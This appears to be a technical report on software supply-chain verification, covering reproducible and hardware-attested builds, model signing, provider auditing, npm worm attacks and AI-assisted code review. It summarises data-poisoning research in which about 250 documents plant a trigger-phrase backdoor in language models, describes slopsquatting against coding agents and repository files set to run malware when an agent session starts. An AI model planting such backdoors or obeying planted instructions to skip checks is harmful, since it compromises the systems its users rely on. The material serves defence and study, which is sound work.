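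David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for this attack, and described it in full in his 2009 dissertation. The test uses a second compiler, $T$, with a different origin from the suspect compiler, $A$. Let $s$ be the source code of $A$, and let $T(s)$ be the program that $T$ produces from $s$.

1. Compile $s$ with $A$, and check that the result is $A$ again.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$ to get $X = T(s)$.
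3. Compile $s$ with $X$ to get $Y = X(s)$.
4. Compare $Y$ with $A$, bit by bit.

$X$ will usually have different bits from $A$, because $T$ translates code in its own way. But if $A$ is an honest translation of $s$, then $A$ and $X$ are two versions of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. Therefore

$$Y = X(s) = A(s) = A.$$

If $A$ contains Thompson's backdoor, it passes the backdoor on when it compiles $s$, but $X$ does not. $Y$ and $A$ then differ.

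The second compiler can have flaws, but it must translate $s$ correctly and must not insert the same backdoor into it. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way. The suspect compiler must also give the same output each time, and the tester has to trust the operating system and the comparison program. Wheeler tested GCC, which compiles much of Linux, using an Intel compiler as $T$.

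A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so people still have to read the source for backdoors. Few people need to run the test, though, because it takes only a few compilations per compiler release, no matter how many programs the compiler later builds.

### Hardware-attested builds

Rebuilding requires access to the source and a build that produces the same bits each time, but a hardware-attested build requires neither. It uses a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and protects it from the software that runs the host computer.

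In Hugenroth and colleagues' design, the processor starts a virtual machine from a public image and measures it, meaning that it hashes the software it loads. A recording program inside hashes the source, runs the build in a sandbox and hashes the result. The hardware then signs a report containing the measurement and both hashes, with a key that the operator of the machine can't read. In *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), a similar system whose developers sell this kind of software, the recipient checks the following:

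- The signature traces back to the chip maker, and the measurement matches a known version of Kettle.
- The hash of the provenance record matches the one in the signed report.
- The hash of the downloaded file matches the one in the provenance record.

These checks are quick and don't require a rebuild. The recipient has to know the measurement of a genuine copy of Kettle, so Arko and Asad make Kettle itself reproducible. One person can rebuild it and publish the measurement, and others can use that measurement to check every program built with that version.

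| | Independent rebuilding | Hardware-attested build |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each check | Repeat the build, or rely on people who did | Check a signature and a few hashes |
| Build has to give the same bits each time | Yes | No |
| Closed-source software | Only people with the source can rebuild it | Outsiders can check which source version went in, without reading it |
| Main cost | Engineers' time to make the build reproducible and keep it so | In Hugenroth's tests, 42 seconds to start and a build about 14% longer |
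| Trust required | At least one rebuilder and their machine | The chip maker, its firmware and whoever has physical access to the machine |

The 14% rises to as much as 68% with a stronger sandbox. Hugenroth and colleagues consider some inner sandbox essential because the hardware measures only the software loaded at the start. Without one, a malicious build script could attack the recording program from inside the virtual machine. Arko and Asad list this protection as future work, so people who rely on Kettle today also have to trust that the code being built contains no such attack.

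Physical access is a larger concern. Hugenroth and colleagues describe encrypted memory as resisting even probes between the processor and memory. But in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that uses such a probe on recent server processors. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks were already outside the scope of its protection, and AMD took the same position. A company that rents machines therefore has to trust the data centre's staff, or at least its physical security.

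Running a reproducible build in environments from two chip makers reduces dependence on either one. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that if the results match, users can rely on the program as long as at least one maker is trustworthy, without having to decide which. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores replacing the hardware with a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler produced a given binary from given source code.

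### Signing the parts of an AI system

Suppose the photo service adds automatic captions, using a model that another company published. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. An adapter is a smaller set of numbers that adjusts the model for a particular task, here describing photos in the service's own style. The service also uses a standing prompt to keep captions short, and serving code to load these parts and run the model. Each part is a file that someone can hash, but a matching hash proves less for some parts than for others.

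| Part | What a matching hash confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers are the ones the publisher signed | How the publisher trained them |
| Training data | Two people hold the same dataset | Whether the training used all of it, and nothing else |
| Adapter | The file is unchanged | Whether the service attached it to the right model |
| Prompt | The stored text is unchanged | Whether the serving code added more text |
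| Serving code | The program is the expected version | Which settings it ran with |

Model signing applies ordinary signing to a large set of files. A program hashes each file, writes the names and hashes into a list and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. Checking a signed model takes little longer than reading it from disk. If the publisher signs only the weights, someone can still swap the adapter without the check detecting it.

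Files in some model formats, such as pickle, a common format for storing Python data, can run code when a program loads them. A valid signature doesn't make such a file safe to open. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks a model before anyone trains or runs it. The gate would reject unsafe formats, scan for malicious code and verify whatever attestations exist. It would then allow the model, block it, or set it aside for a person to examine. For example, it would set aside an unsigned model in a format that can run code.

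An AI bill of materials extends the ordinary list of components to cover the model and how it was made. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents one for research centres that handle sensitive data, such as medical records. The bill includes hashes of the model, the software environment and the results, as well as the settings used to run the model and a description of the training data. If the photo service kept one, it could quickly find every caption model derived from a dataset that turned out to be corrupt.

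### Attested training claims

Tan and colleagues also want developers to sign claims about training, covering the datasets, code, software versions, main training settings, type of chips, and start and end times. Each claim would include the hash of the finished model, so nobody could attach the claim to a different model.

They have not yet tested any of this. Their position paper sets out an evaluation that would measure how many attacks the gate stops, how much delay it adds and whether its reports help people decide what to do. The planned cases include a malicious Python package, unsafe files from Hugging Face (the largest public site for sharing models) and models with planted backdoors.

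Radanliev and colleagues tested their system in a simulated research centre. They report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity", 96.2% precision in matching components to known vulnerabilities, and 63% less manual oversight. Their main test used a model that uses decision trees to predict cancer outcomes and is far smaller and simpler than a language model. The result shows that software can fill in such a record automatically, but a developer could still lie in it, since the field for training data holds a description of the dataset rather than evidence that the model was trained on it.

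Hardware could provide some of that evidence. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) presents a system that uses trusted execution environments to certify properties of confidential datasets and models. A developer could use it to prove a property of a private dataset without publishing the data. The same environment could record the data as a training program reads it, much as Kettle records source code. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, and anyone relying on the record would have to trust every chip that handled the data.

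### Why a model is hard to rebuild

A rebuilder can check `a93f` in minutes. Repeating the training of a large model would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and few outsiders have the data. Even the original developer would rarely get the same weights again, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. In double precision, a standard format that keeps about 16 significant digits,

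$$(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1, \qquad 10^{16} + (-10^{16} + 1) = 0.$$

In the second sum, the computer must first store $-10^{16} + 1$. Numbers of that size are 2 apart in this format, so the computer rounds the result to $-10^{16}$ and the 1 disappears. AI chips usually work with even fewer digits. They split each large sum among many processors, and the grouping can change with the number of chips or the software version. Each training step starts from the previous step's results, so a tiny difference can spread to every weight.

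Running a finished model has the same problem on a smaller scale. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. The rest of the answer may then be quite different.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that always pick the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was batching, in which a server handles several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes how the chips group their sums, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

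The company rewrote the affected calculations to keep the grouping the same, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of SGLang, a popular serving program, reduced the average slowdown to about 34% later the same month. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them with a fixed grouping and discards any that don't match. Only requests that need repeatable answers require this extra computation. Repeatable answers would let an auditor compare hashes, but only if the model, software settings and usually the type of chip are the same.

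### Checking which model answered

If the photo service sends its photos to another company's model instead, it never sees the weights. The provider could save money by using a smaller model or by quantising the right one (storing each weight with fewer bits). In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's open models with answers from the published weights. Answers from 11 of the services followed a measurably different pattern. This statistical test needs no help from the provider. With about ten answers per question, its median chance of detecting the changes the researchers tried was 77%. It can't show whether a difference came from cheating, a bug or an undisclosed setting.

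Stronger checks need some cooperation from the provider. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. An auditor repeats the calculations and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the calculations. In its developers' tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

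*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) can use the answer itself as evidence. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, but if the provider and the auditor start from the same random seed, an honest provider should nearly always pick the token that the auditor's copy would pick. The auditor measures how far each token is from that choice. Within 300 tokens, an answer from a model quantised to 4 bits scored as more suspicious than an honest one in more than 99.9% of comparisons. This adds no work for the provider. A second version, which also uses the model's internal calculations, needed two tokens to reach the same accuracy.

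The auditor has to rerun only a sample. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, and the auditor picks 300 answers at random, the chance of missing every substitution is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

assuming that the test catches each one it examines. That number does not rise with the provider's traffic, so this kind of checking can keep up with very heavy use. However, both methods require a trusted copy of the model. The photo service can run them against an open model, but for a closed one it would need an auditor with access to the weights, or hardware attestation from the provider.

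### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model through its training data, without touching the finished model's files. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes on data that included documents with a secret trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, though it was trained on more than 20 times as much data.

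Producing gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and the experiment doesn't show that more complex behaviour would be as easy to plant. But a model with such a backdoor could pass every check on its files. The publisher's signature would be valid, the bill of materials could correctly name a dataset that nobody knew was poisoned, and an auditor could confirm that the provider ran exactly those weights. Tan and colleagues accept that their gate can't rule out such backdoors, and they recommend task-specific tests for high-risk models. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger phrase, because only the attacker knows it.

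## Checking provenance before software is installed

A provenance record protects the photo service only if a person or a program checks it before the software runs. For a library, that means before installation, because many packages run a script as they install. The coding agent that added archive-reader installed it to test the code it had written, so a check at the pull request would have come too late.

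### The steps of the check

Developers get libraries through a package manager, a program that downloads them from a registry, or public store of packages. A full check before installing archive-reader would go as follows:

1. **Resolve the package.** The package manager turns the name "archive-reader" into an exact version in a particular registry, and does the same for every library that archive-reader needs.
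2. **Compare the hash.** It downloads the file and compares its hash with the one that the photo service recorded when it accepted this version.
3. **Verify the signature and the identity.** It checks that the attestation covers this file, that the signature is valid, and that the repository and build service are the ones the photo service expects.
4. **Apply policy.** The company may also refuse versions with known flaws, or versions less than a day old.
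5. **Block on failure.** If a step fails or a record is missing, the package manager does not install the package.

The hash comparison is weakest for new packages and new versions. The photo service has no recorded hash for them, so it can only compare the download with the registry's hash, which a malicious release also matches. The later steps therefore matter most when an agent adds or updates a library.

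### Whether coding agents check

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents do any of this unprompted. Shan deposited the hypotheses, the choice of projects and the analysis plan before the first trial, so the results could not influence them. In each trial, an agent received a copy of a software project and a request to install it.

The six projects came from a random ranking of 87, three in high-performance computing and three in quantum computing. Shan made nine versions of each:

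- one with no added records
- four with a single valid record: an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation, or a file listing the project's official channels
- two with a signature or an attestation from the wrong signer, as a hijacked release might have
- one with all four valid records
- one with contradictions in the project's own description of itself, such as an out-of-date archive record

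The main study covered three models. Each ran in two programs, one that asked for approval before every command and one that did not. Shan scored the 1,920 trials from logs of the files the agent opened and the commands it ran, and ignored the agent's own reports of its actions.

In nine trials, the agent opened a provenance record before deciding whether to install. It did not run a command to verify a record in any of them, so it made no difference whether a signature was genuine or came from the wrong signer. All nine trials used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.

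| Model | Trials | Opened a record before deciding | Verified a record | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | No fee |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 | $0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | 0 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | 0 | 0 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |

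Adding records had no measurable effect. Agents opened a record in 8 of the 1,344 trials with added records and in none of the 384 trials without them, a difference that could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.50$). Versions with all four records did no better than the rest. The approval step did not help either, with three cases in the 960 trials that included it and six in the 960 that did not. But a script approved every request, where a human might have refused, so this shows only that having to ask for approval does not prompt an agent to check.

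The supplement tested three more capable models on two of the nine versions, the one with no added records and the one with all four. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model, completed only 50 of its 72 trials because the study reached its $100 spending limit. It opened no records, but with so few trials, its true rate of opening them could be as high as 7%.

The setting may have made checking less likely. Users gave the agents a local folder, which offers less reason for suspicion than a package from a public registry. The containers had no network access and little installed beyond the tools for building packages, so the agents may have been unable to verify a signature. Shan also used one fixed prompt in each program, and the agents might have verified signatures if the prompt had asked for verification. The study did not include people, who may skip these checks just as often.

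Research software is also a small part of what agents install, but Shan cites an experiment by Bagmar and Saraf that used ordinary registry packages. The experiment involved seven models and four programs for running them, and no combination detected versions with known flaws.

Shan concludes that the program running the model has to enforce the check. The study did not test such a program, but the case for one would hold even if the rate of checking were not near zero. A model that checked 95% of its installations would still leave one in 20 unchecked, whereas an ordinary program can apply the same rule every time. The photo service could run its own copy of the registry, containing only packages that have passed, and block its agents' machines from reaching any other registry. The check would then work even if an agent forgot about it or followed a malicious instruction to skip it.

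### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices a name that models often invent can register a package under that name and wait for someone to install it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. The first step of the check, confirming that the package exists, then succeeds.

*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) measured how often three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, tried to install an invented package. With ordinary instructions, the rate stayed below 3.5% for all three. Most such attempts fail harmlessly because nobody has registered the name. But if the rate were 1% and a company's agents completed 10,000 similar tasks a month, they would make about 100 attempts a month, and an attacker who had registered just one of those names could get in.

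Provenance offers little protection here. The attacker can get a genuine attestation for the package, and the photo service has no expected repository to compare it with, because the library did not exist before.

The alternative is to check the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a program that extracts package names from a model's code and uses information about each package to flag names that look invented. When it flags one, it prompts the model again, and eventually passes the task to a different model. A company can also require a person to approve any package it has never used. This takes far less work than approving every installation, because most installations are of packages already in use.

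### Malicious releases with valid provenance

In September 2025, the United States' cybersecurity agency warned of a widespread attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attack used a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud. When someone installed an infected package, the worm stole their npm tokens, which work like passwords for publishing, and used them to release infected versions of the victim's packages. According to Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2*, every wave of the attack before May 2026 relied on stolen tokens.

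A release that someone uploads with a stolen token has not been through the project's build service, so a provenance check can catch it. In March 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, identifies the missing provenance as the clearest warning sign.

Later attackers took over the release process itself. TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, used npm's trusted publishing, in which the build service proves its identity with a short-lived token instead of a stored one. On 11 May 2026, an attacker got in as follows:

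1. The attacker opened a pull request from a separate copy of the repository. A badly configured automatic task ran its code with the privileges of the real repository.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release process also used.
3. When the release process next ran, the malicious files copied its identity token from memory and used it to publish.

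OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, all published within about six minutes. The worm they carried then spread to other organisations' packages. SLSA (2026) confirmed that the attestations on these releases were valid and named the correct repository, build instructions and branch. Comparing the attestations with the expected identity would not have revealed anything wrong.

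Vectra AI and others described this provenance as Build Level 3, but SLSA disputes that. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2, and SLSA argues that the isolation required at Level 3 would have prevented this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from altering another's cache. The episode also shows that recipients cannot tell from a valid signature how well the build service protects its builds.

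Both runs that published the malicious versions failed because a test found a problem. SLSA says an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Instead, TanStack learned of it from outside researchers (InfoQ, 2026).

In August, an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. The attacker added a malicious commit, and the project's normal release process built and published it. Likhith found valid provenance on 11 packages released this way, including keyv. The worm inside them then used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of another 433 packages, all in under four hours. Likhith counted 2,212 affected versions, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026)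 reports "over 1,300".

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in late August, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance. In October, Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026) described a weakness in trusted publishing itself.

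| Attack | How the malicious releases got out | Valid provenance | What could have stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, March 2026 | Someone uploaded them with a stolen token | No | Refusing releases without provenance |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Malicious code ran inside the release process | Yes | Isolated builds |
| keyv and related packages, August 2026 | The normal release process built a malicious commit | Yes | A second person's approval of each commit |

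Provenance checks are still useful after these attacks, because they force an attacker to take over a project's account or build process instead of just stealing a publishing token. But keyv's provenance accurately named a commit that its maintainer had never intended to release. Rebuilding from source would probably have exposed the TanStack packages, since a clean machine would not have had the poisoned cache. Rebuilding would not have exposed the malicious files in keyv, because they were in the commit itself.

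npm switched users back to the previous version of keyv within about two hours and had dealt with all 11 affected packages by that evening, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided the bad ones. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime.

Blocking installation scripts would also have stopped the infected keyv package from running its malware automatically, because the malware started from such a script and the library code was unchanged. However, some legitimate packages need these scripts to work. The attacker had also added files to the keyv repository that ran the malware when a developer opened the folder in the VS Code editor or started a Claude Code session there. A developer who copied the repository to read its source could therefore be infected without installing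 anything, so an installation check would never run.

### How many packages have a complete record

A company can block packages that lack provenance only if most of the packages it needs have it. TanStack and keyv show that large npm projects can produce provenance automatically, but elsewhere it can be scarce. In an earlier audit of 30 research projects, Shan found that two published signed releases, one had an attestation and none published an SBOM. That sample is too small and specialised to represent npm or PyPI, but it suggests that a company relying on scientific software would find few attestations. At the same rate, only about 17 of 500 dependencies would have one.

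Even very high coverage leaves gaps in a large program. Suppose the photo service has 500 dependencies, counting the libraries that its libraries use, and each independently has a 99% chance of a complete record. The probability that all of them do is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7%. For an even chance of a full set, each dependency would need a probability of about 99.86%, which allows roughly one missing record in 720. If the service grew to 1,000 dependencies at 99% coverage, the chance of a full set would fall to about 0.004%.

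One team often publishes many packages in the same way, so real dependencies are not independent. If the 500 came from 50 teams with ten packages each, and each team had a 99% chance of complete records for all ten, the probability of all 500 having complete records would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The expected number of missing records is five in both cases, but when teams publish the packages, the missing records come in groups of ten.

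If the gaps were independent, a rule that blocks every release with a missing record would therefore stop the photo service most of the time. The rule needs to allow exceptions. For each of the five packages, someone could examine the current version and record its hash, have that version rebuilt from source, or replace the package. An exception should apply to only one version and expire after a set time. Otherwise, the next release of that package would go through unchecked.

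According to SLSA, few organisations can verify every attestation for all their dependencies. It suggests that a trusted verifier check them once and publish a signed summary for everyone else to check instead. This avoids repeated work, but anyone relying on the summary must also trust the verifier, and the summary can't make up for a record that the package's developers never made.

### What the law requires

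The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents affecting their products. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of finding out.

Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the Act's other duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then need an SBOM in a common machine-readable format for each product, though they don't have to publish it. The SBOM has to cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a company could list archive-reader and leave out the libraries that archive-reader uses. Finding a flaw in one of those libraries would still require a fuller list.

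The Act also requires manufacturers to take due care when they include other people's components. This duty is closer to an installation check than the SBOM requirement is, but it does not prescribe signatures or attestations. Volunteers who publish open-source code without commercial activity mostly fall outside the Act, so the checking is left to the companies that use their code.

The United States has no equivalent law for software in general, and its federal purchasing rules have become looser. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement for suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. Each agency can now decide what evidence to ask for, including SBOMs. Shan cites two measures on AI agents, a federal standards initiative from February 2026 and joint guidance with allied governments from May, but neither requires a company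 to check what its agents install.

### Which costs grow

Each check takes little computation, even as the amount of software grows. A program hashes one file, verifies a few signatures and reads a short proof from the transparency log. If agents install ten times as many packages, ten times as many checks are needed, but computers do that work and can reuse the result when several machines install the same version.

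Coverage is harder to expand because it depends on each library's maintainers, who have to set up a suitable build service and keep it secure. The photo service can't do that for 500 libraries. Each new dependency adds another project whose records may be missing.

Someone also has to maintain the policy. The photo service needs to know which repository and build service to expect for each library, and legitimate projects sometimes change both. If 5% of its 500 dependencies did so each year, someone would have to confirm 25 changes. Approving them automatically would be dangerous, because an attacker who moves a package to a new repository looks much like a maintainer who does. The rules also go out of date. Requiring valid provenance would have stopped the axios attack in March but not the TanStack attack in May.

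Failed checks take up the most human time. Suppose the photo service's agents request 200 new package versions a day and 5% fail the check. At half an hour each, the ten failures would take five hours, which is all the time one of its reviewers has for pull requests each day. Most failures would come from missing records or harmless changes, which would tempt people to approve exceptions without looking. The company could reduce the load by limiting how many new packages its agents may request.

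Cleaning up after a malicious package gets through takes much more work. Likhith advises treating any machine that installed an infected version as compromised and replacing every password and key it could reach. The August worm made that risky because it left behind a program that launches another attack when someone cancels the stolen GitHub token, so people have to find and remove that program first. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit through TanStack on 11 May. Outside investigators began work on 1 June, three weeks after the malicious release, which had taken minutes to publish. They found no evidence that the attackers had altered the code that Grafana's users receive.

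## Dividing code review between people and machines

Provenance checks don't show whether the photo service's decompression routine is any good. Reviewers can't read every change closely enough to judge its quality, so the service's team has to decide which changes people should read and how machines can help review the rest.

### What review is for

Reviewers look for defects. They also learn how the code is changing, and when they approve a change they take some responsibility for it.

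Machines can help most with defects, partly because people miss so many. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites studies at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and the author's intent, and rarely caught deep logic errors. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, had AI agents study 4,176 comments by twelve reviewers on one team's open-source project, turn the recurring complaints into 57 checks, and apply them to about 500 recently merged pull requests.

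The checks found about 700 issues. Human reviewers had raised 43% of those that needed judgement, but only 9% of the missing tests and 5% of the problems that a script could have caught. These figures are rough because the agents could see the original comments. Many of the missed issues may also have been harmless. Cate traced 345 of them, and developers had later fixed the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code. At most six weeks had passed, so this comparison would miss problems that take longer to appear. Still, only 12 of the 57 checks needed judgement, and ordinary programs could do most of the others.

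Sharing knowledge of the code is a part of review that is harder to hand over to machines. Monperrus points out that an agent can explain any change on demand, often more fully than a busy colleague would, though he accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation. But explanations help only the people who read them. Chen and Stratton found that people who already know the code do most of the reviewing. If they stop reading routine changes, fewer of them will know the code well when a risky change arrives.

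A machine can't take responsibility, since a company can't hold it to account for an outage. Kerner reports that a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, asked 377 engineers and leaders who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. 48% chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it. A company that automates review should decide who is accountable before something breaks.

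### Routing a change

A team can divide the work by sending each change through a series of checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. A program classifies the change by who or what produced it and which components it touches. The decompression routine would go into a high risk tier because it handles files from strangers.
2. Fixed checks run, including the tests, a search for known error patterns, and provenance checks on any new library. A change that fails goes back to its author.
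3. A model trained on past incidents scores the risk of the change.
4. An AI reviewer reads the change together with the original request and the component's contract. It approves the change, objects to it or reports that it is unsure.
5. A person who knows the code reviews everything that is high-risk or that the AI reviewer did not clearly approve.

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how, for some properties, a proof can replace reading the code if a program rechecks the proof after every change.

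The team should also have people review a random sample of the changes that the machines approved, to learn what the machines miss. If reviewers read 200 of these changes and find no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1.5%, assuming the reviewers would have noticed them.

In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, suggests that an engineer who owns the area review any change to payments, access rules, database structure or shared interfaces, whoever wrote it.

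Reviewers also need to know where to look within a change. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that a reviewer usually knows which parts of the code a colleague tends to rush, and can ask about anything odd. A model's code looks equally reliable throughout, even if the login check was easy and the database change was a guess. JetBrains and Lund University worked with 17 practitioners on a design for review tools that would mark the risk of each segment.

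### Meta's RADAR

Meta uses a routing system like this on a large scale. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe RADAR, which approves and merges some proposed changes, which Meta calls diffs, without human review. Over a year, the average diff that a person merged grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code, and the number of diffs per developer grew by 51%. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer was merging about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of diffs to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of diffs that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

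RADAR applies different rules depending on where a diff comes from. These are the usual settings, though each organisation within Meta can change them:

| Source of the diff | What Meta requires of the source | Diffs that the risk score lets through | AI review of each diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed transformation, such as moving all code to a new interface | People have approved the transformation itself | All | No |
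| A bulk change written by an AI model | People have vetted the set-up | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER, an AI agent that follows prewritten prompts | The prompt has caused no incidents in 60 days and few reverts or rejections, and stays within a daily limit | Safest 50% for prompts on an approved list, safest 20% for others | Yes |
| A person | The author has a suitable role and belongs to an on-call team | Safest 5% | Yes |

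The risk score predicts how likely a diff is to cause a problem such as a production incident. Meta expresses the cut-off as a percentile, so at P20 only the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores pass. One organisation has effectively switched this step off for bots and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

The AI reviewer then classifies each part of the diff as a kind Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests, or risky, such as logic errors or large structural changes. The reviewer approves a diff only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the diff to a person. The 8 is only a cut-off and doesn't mean that 80% of approvals are correct.

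Approved diffs from bots merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. A human author whose diff passes can merge it immediately and have someone review it later. RADAR waives the later review if the diff passes a stricter check. People always review open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other diffs.

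Much of that gap could exist even if RADAR's review had no benefit, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk score that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 diffs would cause an incident. The score would flag 10,000 diffs, of which 600 (6%) would cause one. Of the other 90,000, 400 (0.44%) would cause one. The flagged diffs would cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, even if nobody reviewed either group. RADAR also selects sources with clean records and kinds of change that rarely break anything, which would widen the gap further.

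The rates also cover about 204,000 diffs that RADAR reviewed but did not merge, so they don't describe only changes that nobody read. More direct evidence comes from Meta's experts, who examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. They made that judgement in hindsight, and they work at the company that built the system.

Meta has since relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety, but they give only overall rates and do not compare incidents before and after the change.

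They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%" compared with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this can't be literal. The reduction is about 70% if they mean that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 times as long, or about 77% if they mean 330% longer. The median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower, but simple changes would probably move faster under any system.

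### How accurate AI reviewers are

RADAR's AI reviewer mainly has to recognise safe changes. To replace people in reviewing ordinary changes, an AI reviewer would also have to find defects in complicated ones.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had nine AI systems review 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects. They chose the pull requests by tracing bugs that developers had fixed back to the changes that introduced them. The best two systems found about 33% of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, found 8.1%, although the AI models that judged the results rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that picks a reviewer because its comments seem useful could therefore choose one that misses most bugs.

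This doesn't show that people would do better. Every defect in the test had made it into the project, so any human reviewer who read the change had either missed the defect or let it through. Finding a third of such defects would be useful. The systems whose design is public were also at a disadvantage, because they could not run the code and used models that are no longer the latest. But the bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some in training. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide what gets merged.

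AI reviewers do far better on short programs with a written requirement. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six recent models correct and faulty versions of small Python and Java programs. The models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, or 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. A pull request may span many files, and its purpose may be unclear, so a team shouldn't expect the same accuracy on its own code.

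Even if an AI reviewer rarely flags correct code, most of its alarms can be false when few changes have bugs. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes have a bug and the AI reviewer flags all 10. At a false rejection rate of 5.9%, it also flags about 58 of the 990 correct changes, so 85% of its alarms are false. If 100 of the changes had a bug and it flagged them all, about a third of its alarms would be false. As coding agents improve and introduce fewer bugs, a larger share of alarms will be false unless the AI reviewers improve too.

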